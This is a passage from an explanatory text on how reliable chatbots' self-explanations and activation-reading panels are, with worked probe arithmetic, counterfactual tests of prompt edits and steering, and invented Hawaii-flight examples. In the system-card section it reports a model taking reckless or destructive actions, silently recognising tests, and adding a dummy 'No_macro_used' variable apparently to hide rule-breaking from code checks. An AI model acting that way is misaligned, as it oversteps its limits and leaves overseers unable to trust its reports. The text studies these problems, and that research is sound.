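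Song and colleagues also compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, after accounting for similarity between models, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that, in the experiments it examines, a simple probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the network's layers process them, performed as well as the model's own reports. Success at those tasks therefore did not require access to any later computation.

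Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest comparison, with 12 model configurations that included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured behaviours such as giving in to a user's objections or breaking a policy, and asked the models to predict their own rates under different conditions. Predictions based on a description of the situation correlated with actual behaviour at only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about AI agents in general gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour better than either, with a correlation of 0.35.

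On some of the tests, models behaved so similarly that there was little for any of them to know about itself in particular, but on two tests of policy-following their behaviour differed widely. On those two, asking a model about itself worked better than asking it about AI agents in general. However, other models' answers about themselves worked about as well or better, so the advantage is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

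These negative results are compatible with Binder's finding, because his team had trained the model specifically to predict itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also found an advantage for self-explanation after training. An ordinary chatbot may not have had such training, and most of the evidence suggests that its claims about its own tendencies rely on general knowledge of AI assistants.

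### Unspoken states in system cards

Some recent *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe internal readings that did not match what the model wrote. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The card also reports that the model often recognises when it is being tested but does not always say so.

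*claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by the commentator akulakov, describes a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote a script that used macros, apparently against its instructions, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" that was set to "True" but had no function in the script. The output of a tool that translates activations into sentences included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but the model's written reasoning did not mention this purpose.

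The tool's interpretation is plausible, and the missing explanation matters to anyone who monitors the reasoning. But someone who saw only the script could have guessed the same purpose from the variable's name, and the tool might have picked it up from the representation of that name. The case would be stronger evidence of a hidden intention if the interpretation had included something that could not be inferred from the script.

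Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports results from natural language autoencoders on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing models. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised a test in 26% of cases. The figure was under 1% for real conversations, so the tool does not find suspicion of a test everywhere. Claude's own text expressed that suspicion far less often than the descriptions did. These omissions do not show how Claude would have replied if a user had asked whether it thought it was in a test.

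### When a stated reason deserves weight

A user who only wants a justification can check the argument itself. If the user wants to know what caused the answer, a chatbot's acknowledgement of an influence is generally better evidence than a denial. A chatbot that says it followed the user's suggestion is probably right, provided that it doesn't say so regardless of whether the suggestion affected its answer. Builders can check this by running the cue experiment on their own model and counting how often it denies a real influence and how often it reports one that wasn't there. They should test the kinds of influence their panel displays, because a chatbot that accurately reports the influence of answer keys may be less accurate about the influence of its guesses about the user.

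A chatbot's written reasoning is most reliable when it concerns information stated explicitly in the user's message. If the chatbot says it took the user's stated budget into account, that deserves more weight than a claim that the user's apparent wealth played no part. Measurements of a chatbot's behaviour are a better guide to how it usually behaves than its own predictions, and even measurements of other models may be better than those predictions.

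The chatbot's account of itself is less likely to be reliable in the Hawaii conversation, because the model would have inferred the traveller's status from indirect signs, the influence would reflect badly on it, and it gave the explanation after the answer. If the chatbot says that a wealthier traveller would have seen the same list, that makes its claim clearer but adds almost no evidence that the claim is true. If it says that it had assumed a small budget, the traveller has a good reason to ask again with the budget stated.

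## How reliable the panel is

A traveller who doubts the chatbot's explanation, "I went by the available routes", may trust the panel's "socioeconomic status: lower, 82%" more. The percentage looks like a measurement because it comes from the model's activations rather than its writing. But to produce it, the panel's builders had to choose training examples, a layer of the network and a scale, and each choice can introduce errors. Even an accurate reading may describe something that did not affect the answer.

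### From activations to a percentage

At each layer, LLaMa2Chat-13B represents a token with 5,120 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the activations are a = (3, 1), and the probe for "lower status" has learned the weights w = (0.7, −0.4) and the constant b = −0.2. The probe first computes

w·a + b = (0.7 × 3) − (0.4 × 1) − 0.2 = 1.5

and then converts the result to a value between 0 and 1:

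p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82

The panel prints this as 82%.

The two MIT panels use a projection score instead. Suppose the direction for a trait is v = (4, −2). Its squared length is 4² + 2² = 20, so the same activations give

s = (a·v) / ‖v‖² = (3 × 4 − 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.5

The projection score is 0.5 because the activations extend half the trait vector's length along the direction. If the activations doubled to (6, 2), the score would double to 1, but the probe's output would rise only from 82% to 96%. Near the top of a probe's scale, large differences in the activations produce small differences in the percentage shown.

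A raw score of 0.5 means little to a lay user, so both MIT panels rescale it. *Neural Transparency* divides each positive score by the highest one the researchers could produce with instructions written to bring out the trait as strongly as possible. If that maximum were 0.8, a score of 0.5 would appear as 63%. If more extreme instructions had reached 2, the same activations would appear as 25%. The researchers also noticed that shorter instructions gave larger scores even when the meaning was the same, so a reading could depend partly on length. Karny and colleagues took their upper and lower limits from simulated conversations. On either panel, "63% empathetic" is a position between the extremes the researchers happened to find, not the share of replies that will be empathetic.

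### What the probes learned from

To train TalkTuner's probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose age, gender, education and status they knew. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations while playing users with assigned attributes. They told the models, for instance, to make a male user's conversation reflect his gender. The conversations therefore contain the signs these two models associate with men, and the probe has fewer of these signs to detect when a man writes differently. GPT-4 checked the labels and agreed with 88% of those for age, 93% for gender and 95% for status, but it couldn't reliably judge education unless the simulated user had stated it.

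Chen and colleagues trained separate probes on each layer, using 80% of the conversations, and tested them on the remaining 20%. At the best layer, the probes identified age correctly in 98% of the test conversations, status in 97%, education in 96% and gender in 94%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test conversations. More importantly, the same models had written both the training and the test conversations.

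The probes were less accurate on text from real people. Chen and colleagues showed the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was on record. The gender probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) was 85%. In the user study, the 78% accuracy after six turns was also well below the figures for generated conversations. Over all turns, including the early ones when the model had little information about the user, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The study had only 8 men and 11 women, most of them highly educated, so the size of that gap is uncertain. But an average such as 78% can hide lower accuracy for one group, so builders should report accuracy for each group separately.

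The reading in the Hawaii example comes from a probe whose accuracy with real travellers is unknown, because the researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status.

Users may also take "82%" to mean that the reading has an 82% chance of being right. That is true only if about 82 of every 100 such readings are correct, which builders can check by collecting all the readings near 82% and counting the correct ones. Accuracy figures like those above don't show this, because they measure how often the top category was right, regardless of the percentage shown with it. A probe trained on generated conversations full of clear signs may also be overconfident about real users, who give fewer clear signs.

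TalkTuner uses a separate probe for each category, so the probes' outputs need not add up to 100%. For example, the three status probes could give 82% for lower, 74% for middle and 5% for upper. If a designer rescaled these to add up to 100%, "lower" would fall to 51%. Both displays would be based on the same activations, but the rescaled one would make it easier to see that "middle" was a close second.

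### Wrong about the user, right about the model

One man in the TalkTuner study asked what to wear, and the chatbot kept suggesting women's clothes. The panel showed that the model represented him as female, and he remarked that it was "actually suggesting dresses". The reading was wrong about him but matched the chatbot's suggestions. Chen and colleagues observed several cases like this.

An accurate panel shows what the model has inferred about the user, even when the inference is wrong. If the model classifies a man as a woman, the panel should read "female", because "male" would hide why the model suggested dresses. Likewise, a panel that shows a wealthy traveller's socioeconomic status as "lower, 82%" is not necessarily broken. The model may well have misjudged the traveller's status, which might be why it left out direct flights.

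The 78% accuracy figure compares readings with the facts about the users, so it combines two kinds of error. In some of the wrong readings, the probe read the model correctly but the model had misjudged the user, while in others the probe may have misread the model. Some of the correct readings could be accidents, where the model was wrong about the user and the probe misread the model. The figures from generated conversations have the same limitation, since they compare readings with the attributes assigned to simulated users.

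The model's behaviour is a better check on whether a probe reads it correctly. If the panel shows "female" and the chatbot suggests feminine clothing, the match supports the reading but doesn't prove it, because something in the user's words could have produced both. Steering removes that possibility, and it usually changed LLaMa2Chat's answers in the expected way.

### Validating the trait scores

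Trait scores have no known fact to be checked against, such as a user's age, so both MIT studies used requested trait levels as a substitute. The researchers had another language model write instructions meant to make a chatbot show a trait at a certain level, such as empathy at 3 out of 10. They then computed the panel's score for each set of instructions and measured how closely the scores followed the requested levels. Their measure, R², is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.

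| | *Neural Transparency* (2025) | Karny and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Instructions per trait | 25, at 5 levels | 100, at 10 levels |
| Layer with the best fit | 20 | 11 |
| R² | 0.73 to 0.90 for five traits, including empathy and toxicity; about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement; 0.34 for hallucination (making things up) | at least 0.90 for all six traits |

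The fit for sycophancy was much better in the later study, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. The later study also left out hallucination, which had the worst fit in the earlier one. In both, the researchers chose the layer with the best fit and reported that fit on the same data, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new instructions.

Karny and colleagues also had three people rate 60 of the instructions. Their ratings differed from the requested levels by about one point out of ten on average, so the instructions seem to have asked for roughly the right amount of each trait. But neither this check nor R² shows whether the chatbot's replies had the trait to the degree the panel indicated. The instructions also ask for the behaviour openly, while in ordinary conversation a trait such as sycophancy usually develops without anyone requesting it.

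Another test used simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. The scores moved in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. For a standard assistant, the empathy score rose by 0.66 in response to messages meant to elicit empathy, while the sycophancy score rose by only 0.06 in response to messages meant to elicit sycophancy. Either those messages hardly made the model more sycophantic, or the score is a poor measure of sycophancy. Rating the replies for sycophancy could show which explanation is right.

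One participant asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The panel's empathy score was negative at every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat the mismatch as the participant's error because they measure participants' accuracy against the panel's own scores. They argue that a model's internal disposition can change while the tone of its text stays the same.

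The panel could also have been wrong. The empathy score fell for two other participants when they asked about practical matters such as retirement savings. In *Neural Transparency*, one example instruction for the unempathetic side told the model to be detached and focus only on facts. If Karny and colleagues used similar instructions, their direction may partly separate factual talk from emotional talk, and practical advice would score as unempathetic even when the chatbot gave it kindly. However, one of those two participants, who could see only a fixed display from before the conversation, called the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", which matches the scores hidden from them. Comparing the scores with ratings by people who have not seen them would be a fairer test than either study's comparison with instructions.

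### Information that is present but not used

A chatbot's activations can contain information that its reply leaves out. In one conversation where LLaMa2Chat refused to name the user's gender, Chen and colleagues found the correct gender among the model's next-word predictions in the middle layers. The last two layers replaced that prediction with the refusal. A panel that read a middle layer would have shown the gender correctly but would not have predicted the reply.

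Eftekharizadeh examined the gap between presence and use in the experiment where an expert's supposed choice drew three models towards wrong options. The models completed the prompt "Why did you choose (X)? Because" on 2,116 questions. Qwen3-1.7B attributed its answer to the expert in 1.8% of cases, Llama-3.2-3B in 0.4% and Qwen3-8B in 6.4%.

Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanations nevertheless used the expert's opinion. The study compared the activations for two versions of each question, in which the expert named different wrong options, and fitted directions that captured the difference. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between the versions, so by this measure the expert's opinion was easy to read from the activations.

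The next step was to remove it. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

a′ = a − (a·v)v

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v. Eftekharizadeh made this edit at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured how the probabilities for the first word of the explanation changed. On the scale used, 1 is the effect of actually having the expert name the other option. If the explanation depended on this representation of the cue, deleting it should have had a noticeable effect.

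Deleting the cue direction had almost no effect. In both Qwen models, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of a real change. To test whether this effect came from the cue, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, then fitted new directions by the same procedure. These directions could not represent the expert's choice, but deleting them still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, above the limit of half set in advance. A more familiar control, a random direction matched to the overall spread of the activations, would not have revealed the problem, because the cue direction clearly outperformed it.

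Copying activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage gave a similar result. The explanation's probabilities shifted by 0.194 when the copied activations came from a run with the same cue and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different cue. Nearly all of the shift therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of its cue.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass one version of the test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the part along v instead of deleting it. But the edit to the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit to the scrambled directions, which could explain its larger effect.

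The explanations may still have used the cue. The edits changed one direction at one position, so the models could have used the cue by another route. The study also kept the answer fixed, so changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish that the explanations used the cue.

A panel's accuracy and the influence of what it reads on the model's output need separate evidence. A panel on one of these models could have correctly shown which option the expert preferred. The evidence that the expert mattered came from asking the questions with and without the cue, and the evidence about the explanations came from changing the activations. Builders who use steering to support a panel's reading should repeat it with a direction fitted to scrambled labels and report the size of both edits.

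TalkTuner's steering results are more convincing than these tiny effects, because the changes were visible in the answers and matched the chosen attribute. However, Chen and colleagues used strong edits to produce them, changing ten layers throughout each reply.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, which finds recurring components in the activations without a fixed list of categories, has two parts. An encoder turns the activations *a* into a much longer list of feature values *f*, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In a common version, training minimises

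‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ|f|

where *â* is the rebuilt version and *λ* sets the penalty for using many features at once. The penalty encourages the network to describe each activation with a few features. People or language models then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "luxury goods".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several ways a panel can go wrong. Some features are dead, meaning they never activate, and others duplicate one another. A single concept may split into several narrower features, or a narrow feature may absorb part of a general one. For example, a panel that tracks a "wealth" feature might show nothing when a user mentions a yacht, because a separate "yacht" feature activates instead. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also change the features, so two panels for the same chatbot might show different ones. Labels can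 also be wrong, since they summarise the examples somebody looked at and may not fit the next conversation.

### Readings in sentences

To build activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave further training to a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activations *a* from the model under study to the oracle's own activations *h* at each placeholder:

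h′ = h + ‖h‖ · a/‖a‖

The scaling gives both parts the same length, so the oracle receives the direction of *a* but not its strength. It then writes an answer as usual. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, which include answering questions about a chatbot's instructions, classifying texts with a yes or no, and predicting the words before or after a given set of activations.

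Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. When a model hinted at a word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When a model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle also outperformed earlier interpretability methods on models that acted on a user's gender while denying that they knew it, a task close to what a panel like TalkTuner's has to do. These advances help auditors, who can follow up a lead, but a panel that was right about 21% of what it reported would mislead most users.

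*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles often hallucinate, inventing specific details about the model's reasoning that the activations do not support. They also give answers too vague to be shown false. A subtler problem is *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding words from the activations and answers from those words. Such an answer may be correct, and on a panel it would look like independent evidence about the model's internal state, but anyone could have reached it by reading the chat.

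Some oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. When Bauer and colleagues asked an earlier oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, its answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic reasoning from the rest fairly well, with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A panel that showed only the written answer would have left out most of the useful information.

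Bauer and colleagues reduced some of these errors with better training questions, activations from several layers and a stronger injection, but the improved oracles still hallucinate often. Even with further training on specific tasks, they never outperformed a simple probe. This suggests that an oracle would add little to a panel that answers a fixed question, such as what the user's income bracket is.

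One easy safeguard is to ask the same question several times. On a version of the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. A panel that followed this rule would be far more reliable, but it would show nothing about four times out of five.

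Natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations without known answers. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. Bauer and colleagues expect this to become a better basis for training oracles. However, a close match shows only that the description contained enough information for the second model to rebuild the activation. The description "a student in Ohio with little money" might allow a good reconstruction because it mentions the lack of money, even if the activation contains nothing about Ohio.

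Bauer and colleagues suggest building training questions from topics that recur across many descriptions of the same activation, and a panel could filter its descriptions the same way. This would help remove details that appear by chance, but not text inversion. If the Hawaii traveller had asked for cheap hotels earlier in the chat, every description might mention a tight budget, and the panel would still not show whether the budget had affected the flights.

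## Testing which account is right

Whether the Hawaii traveller's apparent status affected the list of flights depends on what the chatbot would have listed otherwise, and an experiment can measure that. A *counterfactual test* changes one thing, in the prompt or in the activations, and measures how often the answer changes. Testing two conflicting accounts takes five steps:

1. State both predictions. Write down what each account implies for a changed question, and define the behaviour with a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this answer leave out direct flights?"
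2. Edit the prompt. Change the one feature on which the accounts disagree and leave everything else alone.
3. Sample many answers to each version, with the settings the chatbot normally uses.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in each version.
5. Steer the internal attribute while the prompt stays the same, and compare the rates again.

Steps 2 to 4 test the influence of an input, such as a remark the user made. They can't show which internal state carried that influence, because a remark about a warehouse job might suggest low status, a small budget or unusual working hours. Only step 5 tests the variable that the panel displays. Outsiders usually have to stop at step 4 if the model is closed.

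Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one answer per version is not enough. In the real Hawaii case, Chen and colleagues had LLaMa2Chat always choose the most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer for each setting. Their result shows that steering can change that answer, but not how often direct flights would disappear in ordinary use. A participant in their user study asked for a 10-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after he set his status to "low", but a single comparison can't rule out chance.

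### CHIVE and the misread function

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) automates the first four steps. Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks presented it in August 2026 in *Would this change your answer?* CHIVE gives a model several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question then stays fixed, so nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit the results.

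Opus next edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every answer. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support Opus's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script for a rain animation. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit. When Opus renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

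| Version of the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Both renamed, "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Both renamed, "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

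The names seem to mislead Gemma when both suggest limits, while the rest of the script makes little difference. The last row is harder to interpret. Asking for bugs halved the error rate, so Gemma may overlook the bug partly to seem helpful, although Opus's report lists that idea as "refuted". The CHIVE researchers expect many of these written explanations to be partly wrong, so they base their evaluations only on the measured changes.

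An investigation of this kind cost about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, half for the experiments and most of the rest for five rounds of judging. A lighter version, with 10 answers per edit and one round of judging, cost about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study. The researchers report that other investigator models succeeded at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

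### Steering the attribute

Pushing the activations hard shows only that an attribute *can* influence the answer. To test whether it did in a particular conversation, a researcher can keep the signs of low status in the prompt and move the activations back towards where they would be without those signs. If the chatbot then omits direct flights about as rarely as it did after the prompt edit, the signs probably have most of their effect through the model's representation of status.

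*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), which reads and steers 13 user attributes in three open models, suggests a natural size for the push. Its steering vectors have the form

Δv = μ_target − μ_source

where each μ is the average representation of one group of users, such as those of middle or lower status. Adding Δv once moves the model about as far as the two groups typically differ. A much larger push may produce activations that never occur in conversation. Such activations may also be why TalkTuner's reading directions steered less well than its control directions. In Chen and colleagues' example for older users, moving along the reading direction took the activations outside their usual range.

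Testing several steering strengths helps, because a real influence should usually grow as the steering gets stronger. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models on the opening messages of 20 conversations and asked an outside model which of two answers sounded, for instance, happier or more impulsive. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, the outside model identified the intended answer more often as the strength increased. The strengths should be set in advance. Eftekharizadeh warns that raising the strength until the text changes amounts to searching for a positive result.

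Pushing in any direction may change the answer, so the test also needs a control direction. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* uses a random direction, pushed over the same range of strengths. A direction fitted to scrambled labels is a stricter control.

Steering one attribute may also change others. A push towards lower status, for example, might change the model's representation of the user's education, although Chen and colleagues assumed that the model represents each attribute independently. Checking the panel's other readings after the push would reveal some of these side effects.

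Testing a feature on unrelated questions can reveal other effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steers features on three questions about a model's interests and three practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Its central finding is that a feature's label may describe when the feature is active without describing what it causes. For example, a "luxury goods" feature might be active whenever a user discusses yachts but not affect the prices the chatbot recommends.

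*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) combines both kinds of test in a hiring task. When the researchers added realistic details to the prompts, such as a company's name and culture, the models' interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. The models also inferred race and gender from subtle signs such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers then neutralised directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender. This reduced the difference to below 2.5% in every scenario and typically below 1%, which is good evidence that the bias depended on information along those directions.

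The two tests can also give different results:

| Prompt edit | Steering | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The remark matters, probably through the represented attribute. |
| Changes the answer | No change | The remark matters through another route, or the steering direction misses the attribute. |
| No change | Changes the answer | The model can use the attribute, but this remark had little effect on it, or the push was unrealistically strong. |
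| No change | No change | These tests have not established an influence. |

The wording of the last row is deliberately weak because, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, the influence might take a route the test didn't touch.

### A worked test for the Hawaii flights

The numbers in this example are invented. A traveller from Los Angeles asks how to get to Hawaii and mentions having just finished a night shift at a warehouse. The remark hints at the traveller's socioeconomic status. The example leaves out a budget because a chatbot does nothing wrong by recommending cheap flights to someone who asked for them.

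Removing the remark should leave the list unchanged if the chatbot's stated reason is right, and should add direct flights if the panel's account is right. The tester replaces the remark with "I've just finished work" and collects 30 answers to each version. The chatbot leaves out direct flights in 24 answers with the remark and 6 without it.

The rates are 80% and 20%, so the difference is 60 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

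(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. Here the square root is √(0.16/30 + 0.16/30) = 0.103, so the interval is 60 ± 20 points, or about 40 to 80. If the remark made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 such experiments. The routes cannot be the whole reason for the list.

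The tester then restores the remark and steers the represented status towards "middle":

| Version (30 answers each, invented) | Direct flights left out |
|---|---|
| With the remark | 24 |
| Without the remark | 6 |
| With the remark, status steered towards "middle" | 9 |
| With the remark, equal push along a scrambled-label direction | 23 |

Steering removes most of the remark's effect, while an equal push in a control direction removes almost none of it. This supports the reading as an account of the cause. The small gap between 9 and 6 could be chance, or the remark could also have a minor effect through another route.

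Thirty answers per version are enough here only because the effect is large. With the same rates and 10 answers per version, the interval would widen to about 25 to 95 points. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, a typical experiment with 30 answers per version would give an interval from about −4 to 44 points, which would not rule out zero effect. With 100 answers per version, the interval would run from about 7 to 33 points.

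Testers should also decide beforehand how large a difference matters. CHIVE counts an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 points and as having no effect if it moves by 15 or less. These limits suit a search for clear causes, but the hiring models' 12% difference would count as no effect. A tester would need several hundred answers per version to detect a bias of that size reliably.

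Long conversations are also harder to test. If the remark about the warehouse came several turns earlier, the chatbot's later replies may already reflect it, for instance by recommending budget hotels. Editing only the remark would leave those hints in place, so the test might miss a real influence. Regenerating the later replies avoids this, but it changes more than the remark.

### Whether a panel can predict the result

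A panel would be more useful if people could predict from its readings how such a test would turn out. *Would this change your answer?* examined this for three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim that a specific edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. Opus estimated the probability that the claim was true, sometimes from the transcript alone and sometimes with up to five queries to one of the tools. It could not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would have been running the test.

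The table shows how well the estimates separated true from false among 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other models in place of Opus.

| Model making the estimate | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
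| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the estimates, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. More queries did not help, and neither did a night of automated attempts to find better instructions for using the tools. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in three. When these descriptions changed Opus's predictions, they mostly shifted them towards no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that didn't, leaving its overall accuracy roughly unchanged.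 People who use a panel could also mistake the absence of a visible cause for evidence that there was none.

The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies where researchers planted a hidden behaviour through fine-tuning (further training). According to the CHIVE researchers, planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, so a tool that reports it adds little to what the auditor can already read in the transcript.

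The researchers didn't test simple probes like TalkTuner's. A probe might reveal a guess about the user that is hard to see in the transcript. But it also shows only that an attribute is present, so builders should expect the same difficulty identifying causes until they have tested their own panel in this way.

The experiments did prove useful as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to answer whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score. The training also carried over to planted hints, which the training data had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still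 gave that answer too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

The models probably did not use introspection to predict their own behaviour, because a different model with the same training data predicted it equally well. Training the models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. Their explanations often contained confident, specific predictions that were wrong, which misled the stronger models that read them.

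### What to believe before testing

Until someone runs a test, a user can only estimate the probability that the traveller's status influenced the list. The estimate depends on how common such influences are and how often each account is wrong. The following numbers are again invented.

Suppose that status influences the answers to 20% of questions like this one. The panel flags status in 90% of the cases where it has an influence and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. After a flag, the probability of a real influence is

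(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.34 = 53%

The panel detects nearly every real influence, but its flags are right only slightly more than half the time, because cases without an influence are four times as common and produce many false flags. If status influenced only 5% of answers, as might be true of questions about spelling, a flag would be right 19% of the time.

The chatbot then denies that status played a part. Suppose it does this in 95% of the cases where status had an influence and 98% of the cases where it had none. The probability becomes

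(0.53 × 0.95) / (0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.98) = 52%

The denial is almost no evidence against the influence, because the chatbot would probably have denied it either way. This calculation assumes that the panel and the chatbot err independently. If the same misleading words in the conversation affect both, the second account adds even less evidence.

Measured rates can be less favourable to a panel than the invented ones. In CHIVE's analysis of the natural language autoencoder, a judge model found at least one clue supporting the suspected cause for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. At these rates, a flag would raise the probability from 20% to only 28%.

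A chatbot's failure to mention a cue can also be more informative than the invented denial. On exam questions with a planted cue, the untrained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B named the cue in 38% of the cases where it had mattered and 3% of those where it hadn't. If the Hawaii chatbot had these rates, its failure to mention status would lower the probability that status mattered from 53% to 42%. But when the cue was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, the same model never named it. If the Hawaii chatbot never named status either, its silence would leave the probability at 53%.

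Builders can estimate the rates for their own system by running counterfactual tests on a sample of conversations. Checking how accurately a probe reads status cannot replace these tests, because it doesn't measure how much status influences the chatbot's answers.

### When both accounts are partly right, or both are wrong

The traveller's status and the available routes could both have shaped the list. To separate them, the tester can vary both at once by adding a timetable to the prompt, either with direct flights or without them. In this invented example, the numbers again show how many of 30 answers leave out direct flights:

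| | Timetable includes direct flights | Timetable has none |
|---|---|---|
| With the warehouse remark | 12 | 30 |
| Without the remark | 1 | 30 |

The chatbot uses the available routes, since it never lists a direct flight that isn't in the timetable. But when direct flights are available, it omits them far more often for the warehouse worker. Its explanation, "I went by the available routes", is therefore true but incomplete, and a panel that presented status as the only cause would also be incomplete.

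A test also measures an influence across many answers, which leaves some doubt about any single one. In the main Hawaii example, the chatbot left out direct flights in 80% of answers with the remark and 20% without it. If the remark never makes an omission less likely, about a quarter of the omissions with the remark would have happened anyway, so the traveller can be about 75% confident that status affected this list.

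If neither account's suggested edit changes the answer, both accounts are wrong. For example, the traveller might have asked earlier about a trip with a connection in Denver, and the chatbot might have followed that pattern when it left out direct flights. Changing the remark or the timetable would then have little effect, but removing the earlier question would bring the direct flights back.

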